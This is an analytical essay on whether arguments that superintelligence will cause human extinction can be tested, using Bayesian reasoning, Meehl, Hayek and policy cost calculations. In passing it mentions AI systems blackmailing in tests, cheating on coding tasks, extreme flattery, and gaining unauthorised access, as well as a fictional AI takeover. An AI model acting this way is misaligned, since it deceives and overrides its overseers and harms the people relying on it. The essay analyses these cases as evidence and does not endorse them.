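Yudkowsky and Soares divide predictions into hard calls, such as the date of an invention, and easy calls. *Book Review*, a long summary of their book, quotes their general rule that "pathways are harder to predict than endpoints." In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk quotes their example of an ice cube dropped into a glass of hot water. Nobody can calculate where each molecule will be ten minutes later, but the cube will almost certainly have melted, because nearly all the possible paths end that way. Yudkowsky and Soares think the outcome for people is similarly predictable if somebody builds superintelligence soon.

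We can easily predict that the ice cube will melt because we know how much heat is in the glass. If 20 grams of ice at freezing point go into 200 grams of water at 80°C, all the ice melts and the water settles at about 65°C. If 200 grams of ice go into 20 grams of water at the same temperature, only about a tenth of the ice melts. The molecules are equally unpredictable in both cases, so the endpoint depends on the quantities of ice and water, not on our ignorance of the path.

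Their other main example is chess. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that people can't predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish, but can easily predict that it will beat them. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Belief in Intelligence* describes a passenger being driven to the airport by a friend through a city the passenger doesn't know. The passenger can't predict the turns but can predict that they will arrive at the airport.

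In both cases, we know the goal. But Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can predict what a mature AI will want, so they also need the premise that almost any goal would lead it to use up what people need to live. That premise is close to Thorstad's Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and the endpoint they predict can't be more certain than the premise.

Matthew Barnett objected in 2024 that this kind of reasoning seems to reverse the usual pattern in forecasting, where the near future is easier to predict than the distant future. Defenders answered that scientists can predict the climate of 2100 but not the weather in two months. Barnett replied that this compares an average with a single day. The fair comparison is between the climate in 2040 and in 2100, or between the weather in three days and in ten, and the earlier one is usually easier to predict.

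A better example from the same exchange is a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can predict the minute in which it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is 1 in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. Its later state is therefore easier to predict than its earlier ones. But this prediction depends on the half-life, which physicists have measured. If it were a thousand years, the atom would almost certainly still be there after an hour. Barnett accepts that endpoints are sometimes easier to predict, as in chemical reactions, where there are strong reasons to expect a particular equilibrium. He has not seen a comparable reason to expect a particular equilibrium after advanced AI arrives, let alone one in which everyone is dead.

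Predicting an endpoint usually means predicting something about the path. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* gave the example of a pinball, which we know will reach the bottom because we expect it to move down from nearly every point it can reach. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it should appear in the sky next month, though not what colour it is. So it is reasonable to ask Yudkowsky and Soares what their theory implies about the systems that come before superintelligence, even though it is unreasonable to ask them for next year's AI headlines.

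### Whether the theory is unfalsifiable

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory implies nothing testable about AI systems earlier than superintelligence. They don't ask for an example of a hostile superintelligence, but they call a theory about how AI training works "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no testable predictions about earlier systems. They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee how easy it would be to make language models behave in a friendly way, and then said their theory had always been compatible with this.

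In reply to Barnett's earlier criticism, Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project forecaster, gave a different account of falsifiability, which he treats as a relation between two theories. If "superintelligence will kill everyone" and "superintelligence will be fine" predict the same observations until it is too late, those observations can't favor either theory, and the optimistic one is as untestable as the pessimistic one. This is unfortunate, but it is no reason to prefer either. He still thinks it is useful to ask whether particular people, like fortune-tellers, avoid making predictions that their rivals wouldn't also make.

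Another commenter objected that falsifiability can be one-sided. If Jesus returns tomorrow, that refutes the claim that he never will, but if he doesn't, the claim that he will return some day survives. Kokotajlo answered that anyone who expects a return must give some small probability to tomorrow, so each day without one is a little evidence against the claim that he will return. This is right, but the strength of the evidence depends on how the theory spreads its probability over time, which a pure endpoint claim doesn't specify.

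Barnett and colleagues also treat present-day AI as evidence against the theory. They say the theory "would most naturally predict" that these systems plot to kill everyone, yet millions of people use them every day in situations that training never covered and rarely if ever catch them doing so. This argument is hard to reconcile with the charge that the theory predicts nothing about current systems. If the absence of plotting counts against the theory, then the theory makes at least one testable prediction, and the evidence so far goes against it.

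Yudkowsky and Soares have a similar difficulty. They say a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because developers trained it until it sounded friendly. But they also list six kinds of bad behaviour, including blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery, and say these look just like what their theory predicts. If such incidents raise the probability of the theory, their absence would have had to lower it. Barnett and colleagues think the list supports a rival theory, that AI systems have picked up human drives, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter too. A useful test would look for failures that only one of the theories predicts, such as harmful behaviour in ordinary use that has no human precedent.

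Barnett and colleagues compare suspecting a friendly AI to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker could be planning to poison everyone, but without specific evidence the idea is implausible. That is mainly because people have long experience of coworkers, very few of whom turn out to be poisoners. Friendliness is weak evidence, since a poisoner would act friendly too. Nobody has comparable experience of AI systems that could take over if they tried, so the analogy doesn't settle how suspicious of them to be at the start.

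### How much a successful prediction is worth

In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967), the psychologist Paul Meehl explained why directional predictions are weak tests. He contrasted physical theories, which typically predict a number, with psychological theories, which mostly predict only that one group will score higher than another. Almost any two groups differ a little, so a large enough study will find a difference, and it will lie in the predicted direction about half the time even if the theory is worthless.

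Bayes' rule turns this into a measure of evidence:

odds after = odds before × P(result if the theory is true) / P(result if the rival is true)

The top of the fraction can't be more than 1, so if the result has a 50 percent chance under the rival view, a successful prediction can at most double the odds. If the result has a 5 percent chance under that view, success can multiply the odds by up to 20.

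| Successful prediction | Chance under the rival | Largest multiplier | A theory that started at 10% reaches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One direction | 50% | 2 | 18% |
| A narrow range of dates | 5% | 20 | 69% |
| Five independent directions | 3% | 32 | 78% |

The last row follows Lykken's (1968) recommendation in *Statistical Significance in Psychological Research* to test a theory through many predictions, since one confirmed direction adds little support. The predictions have to be independent, so five measures of the same tendency in the same model are closer to one prediction than to five.

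A failed prediction can count more heavily against a directional claim that its supporters hold firmly than against a dated one, provided that somebody can check the direction. Suppose a theory gives its directional prediction a 95 percent chance and a rival theory gives it 50 percent. Success multiplies the theory's odds relative to the rival by only 1.9, but failure cuts them to a tenth. Now suppose another theory gives its narrow date range a 50 percent chance, which would be confident for a forecast about technology, and its rival gives that range 5 percent. Success multiplies the odds by 10, but failure only about halves them.

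Better data can even make a directional test less informative. For example, unrelated causes might push the result 0.1 standard deviations up or down at random when a theory is false, while the effect is 0.5 when it is true. With 50 people in each group, the false theory gets a statistically significant result in the predicted direction about 4 percent of the time and the true one about 71 percent, so a success multiplies the odds that the theory is true by about 18. With 5,000 people in each group, the false theory succeeds half the time and the true one always does, so the multiplier drops to 2. *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026) notes that readers easily miss this. Better instruments make tests harder for a theory to pass in physics but usually easier in psychology.

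The problem comes from keeping only the sign of the effect and discarding its size, since the larger study would also show clearly whether the effect is nearer 0.1 or 0.5. Meehl (1990) makes the same contrast between strong theories, which risk refutation by predicting numbers, and weak ones. AI researchers who test millions of transcripts will nearly always find some difference between two models, so finding that the more capable model showed a behavior more often is little evidence for a theory unless the theory predicts how much more often.

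Kokotajlo is right that a test always compares theories, so the 50 percent in these calculations depends on the rival theory. If both theories equally expect more capable models to find more loopholes, seeing this happen doesn't change the odds. If the rival theory expects the opposite direction with 90 percent confidence, a correct prediction can multiply the odds by 10.

### Hayek's defence of predicting patterns

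The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that some sciences can't do much better than weak predictions. In his Nobel lecture, he argued that in fields such as economics, which study complex phenomena, people can only ever measure some aspects of events. As an example, he said that the theory that total demand determines employment was probably the only account of widespread unemployment with strong quantitative support. He thought the theory was fundamentally false, even though this support had made it persuasive.

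On this view, such sciences can predict patterns. Econlib's *Theory and Method in Economic Science* quotes Hayek's description of this as an explanation of "the appearance of certain patterns or orders" and not of individual events. For example, an economist can predict that capping rents well below the market level will cause a shortage of flats, but not which tenants will go without. Hayek held that these predictions are testable, and this one is, because a glut of empty flats after a rent cap would count against it.

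*Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a paper on Hayek's method, distinguishes two reasons why predictions lose precision. People may lack the data to fill in a model, or the model may be so incomplete that even full data wouldn't yield a precise answer. Both problems occur in AI risk arguments. Carlsmith's takeover inequality has a definite form, but nobody can measure the values in it. Even someone with perfect statistics couldn't derive a rate from the six steps of gradual disempowerment, because they don't include a rule for how the system changes over time.

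Hayek's defence helps arguments about repeated events more than arguments about extinction. Developers race repeatedly, and organisations hand over many decisions to AI, so researchers can check whether the pattern recurs. Human extinction would happen once and leave nobody to record it. The defence therefore covers the mechanism that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, if that mechanism also operates in weaker systems, but not the extinction they predict.

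### What a quiet year can refute

Each year without a catastrophe is stronger evidence against some theories than others. Under a constant hazard of λ per year, the probability of surviving t years is exp(−λt). If there is no danger, that probability is 1. Surviving t years therefore multiplies the odds of the constant-hazard theory, relative to the no-danger theory, by exp(−λt).

Suppose someone begins by giving each of the following theories a 50 percent chance against the no-danger theory. After some years without a catastrophe, the probabilities are:

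| Theory | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant hazard of 0.2 a year | 45% | 27% | 12% |
| Constant hazard of 0.01 a year | 50% | 49% | 48% |
| Hazard of 0.2 a year above a capability threshold, which AI has a 10% a year rate of crossing | 50% | 46% | 38% |
| The same hazard, when everyone agrees that AI hasn't yet crossed the threshold | 50% | 50% | 50% |

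Ten years without a catastrophe nearly rules out a high constant yearly risk but is only weak evidence against a low one. A single year without a catastrophe also barely lowers the probability of a theory in which the risk begins only after AI crosses some threshold. This holds even if the theory says that crossing the threshold makes catastrophe certain within a year. If the theory started at 50 percent probability, and it implied a 5 percent chance that AI had crossed the threshold before the year began, a year without a catastrophe would lower its probability only to 48.7 percent.

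The values in the third row fall over time only because that theory includes a rate at which AI approaches the threshold. Without such a rate, a supporter can say after every year without a catastrophe that the threshold must be higher. That inference is fair once or twice, but it becomes an evasion if no supporter will ever name a capability at which survival would count against the theory. Naming one would make the theory refutable without giving a date, because the test would begin whenever AI reached that capability.

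The fictional story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book shows how hard it is to test their argument against evidence. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus 2025) describes the story's AI, Sable, which can solve the Riemann hypothesis when its training ends and then takes over the world. But Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story as only one way things could go, so an AI that matched Sable at mathematics without attempting a takeover would be very little evidence against their argument. Quirk worried that readers who quibbled with the story's details might think they were answering the whole thesis.

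Whether smaller accidents occur can be better evidence than the absence of a catastrophe. Suppose a theory puts the hazard of catastrophe at 0.02 a year and also implies 50 lesser incidents for every catastrophe, or one a year. Under this theory, three years without a catastrophe have a 94 percent chance, so they are only weak evidence against it. Three years without even a lesser incident have a 5 percent chance, which would cut the theory's odds to a twentieth. People have recorded incidents, including the break-ins by Claude models during tests in 2026, so nobody can cite a clean record against such a theory.

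People disagree about whether smaller incidents should come before a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between "before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. They argue that engineers can test their methods only before the gap, and that the methods have to work after it on the first try. Barnett and colleagues don't expect a sharp line. They expect AI systems to spend a long time in a middle range, like Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. People could notice and correct problems during that time. Kraus finds that Yudkowsky and Soares's book doesn't make clear why the division should be so sharp.

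If Barnett and colleagues are right about the middle range, a long, uneventful passage through it would be good evidence of safety, and an eventful one would be good evidence of danger. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, neither would reveal much about what happens afterwards. The complaint about falsifiability therefore depends largely on how the hazard changes with capability, and people who disagree about that will also disagree about how to interpret each uneventful year.

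### Tests that directional arguments do support

An argument without a date can still predict something that would be surprising if the argument were wrong, such as the order in which things happen. If four stages were equally likely to come in any order, the chance of guessing the order would be 1 in 24, or about 4 percent, so a correct prediction of the order is as strong evidence as a correct prediction of the narrow date in the table above. Gradual disempowerment, for example, implies that organisations first delegate work to AI, then institutions depend less on people, then institutions respond less to what people want, and finally people find it harder to win influence back. Researchers could look for that sequence across industries or regions that adopt AI at different times. However, an optimist would also expect delegation to come first, so only the later stages would help distinguish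 the two views.

A second kind of test is to look for a dose-response relationship, in which more of the cause brings more of the effect. If researchers rank five groups of developers by how fierce their competition is, and safety testing falls at every step, the probability of getting that order by chance is 1 in 120. The prediction has to specify beforehand the range of competition it covers. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams raises the danger in some conditions and lowers it in others, so a reversal might refute the general claim that more competition means more danger and still be consistent with the model.

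Interventions give clearer evidence because researchers control the cause. If a model gains unauthorised access because it has weighed the benefits against the risks, it should do so less often when evaluators raise the chance of detection or offer a permitted way to finish the task. A model that does it out of confusion or habit would respond less, or not at all. To test the argument about specification gaming, a lab could give a better grader to a random half of its training runs. If the argument is right, true performance should keep improving for longer in those runs. Researchers can also switch a condition on and off. With four switches, the effect would go the predicted way every time by chance only 1 time in 16.

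All these tests use systems too weak to cause a catastrophe. A successful test would support the mechanism behind an argument, but extending the result to much stronger systems requires a further premise about continuity between weaker and stronger systems. Kraus and the book disagree about that premise.

People who disagree about AI risk can also look for tests together. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and drew up 75 forecasting questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views. They scored the questions by how much information each would provide about whether AI will cause human extinction. A question about a dramatic event can score badly if the event is unlikely. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 10 percent and would raise it to 30 percent after an event that has a 1 percent chance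 of happening. If the event doesn't happen, as is 99 percent likely, the estimate will fall only to 9.8 percent. A less dramatic question with an even chance of moving the estimate to 15 or 5 percent is far more useful.

### When a direction is enough to act on

Yudkowsky and Soares argue on their website that by the time anyone knows when dangerous AI will arrive, it may be too late for countries to respond. "We need to be able to act from a position of uncertainty", they write. Whether people can act sensibly under uncertainty depends on what they give up by acting, how long the action takes to prepare and how long it lasts.

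Let a measure cost c a year and remove a share q of a hazard h, and let the catastrophe cost L. The measure is worth having in a given year if qhL is greater than c, that is, if

h > c / (qL)

Suppose a catastrophe would cost L = 10,000 and a measure would cut the hazard, the yearly chance of that catastrophe, by a fraction q = 0.1. A measure that costs 1 a year, such as a reporting rule, pays for itself if the hazard is above 0.1 percent a year. One that costs 100 a year needs a hazard above 10 percent. If the hazard is zero until AI crosses a threshold and 20 percent a year afterwards, both are worth having after the threshold. But if governments adopt them ten years too early, the cheap one wastes 10 and the expensive one wastes 1,000, a tenth of the cost of the catastrophe. An argument that predicts only a direction is therefore nearly enough to justify the cheap measure, provided there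 is also some reason to think the danger isn't negligible. Justifying the expensive one requires a date, or at least good evidence that the threshold is near.

A long preparation time favours starting early, even if nobody knows when the danger will arrive. Suppose the danger is equally likely to arrive at any time between 5 and 25 years from now, and a defence, such as a trained corps of inspectors, takes 10 years to build. The defence has a 75 percent chance of being ready in time if work starts today, and a 50 percent chance if work starts in five years. Waiting reduces the chance only if the danger could arrive before the delayed defence is ready. If the danger could not arrive for at least 25 years, the defence would be ready in time even after a five-year wait.

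Temporary measures depend most on timing. If a one-year pause helps only in the year when a dangerous system would otherwise appear, and that could be any of the next 20 years, a pause at a random time has a 5 percent chance of being useful. A forecast that narrowed the range to two years would raise this to 50 percent. Given how badly forecasters have dated AI progress so far, a government might prefer to start the pause when a model passes some capability test. This avoids the need for a date but assumes that a model will pass the test before the danger arrives, with enough time left to act. If AI can go from harmless to overwhelming with little warning, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear, the pause may start too late.

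They want an international agreement to shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence. Quirk is less sure than they are that such an AI would turn on people, but supports stopping anyway and doesn't think it matters whether the probability is 10, 50 or 90 percent. This reasoning needs no date if the rule only bans building superintelligence itself, because people give up almost nothing while nobody can break the rule, and it applies whenever somebody can. But nobody knows how far below superintelligence the dangerous threshold lies, so the rule has to stop development some distance short of superintelligence. People would then go without any useful AI within that margin for as long as the rule lasts. Kraus notes that less drastic measures could also be valuable, particularly if superintelligence turns out to be fairly easy to align and control. Countries could begin with the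 parts of an agreement that are cheap and slow to set up, such as tracking advanced chips, and delay the halt until they have better evidence about where the threshold is. That order makes sense only if they get the evidence before AI development reaches the threshold.
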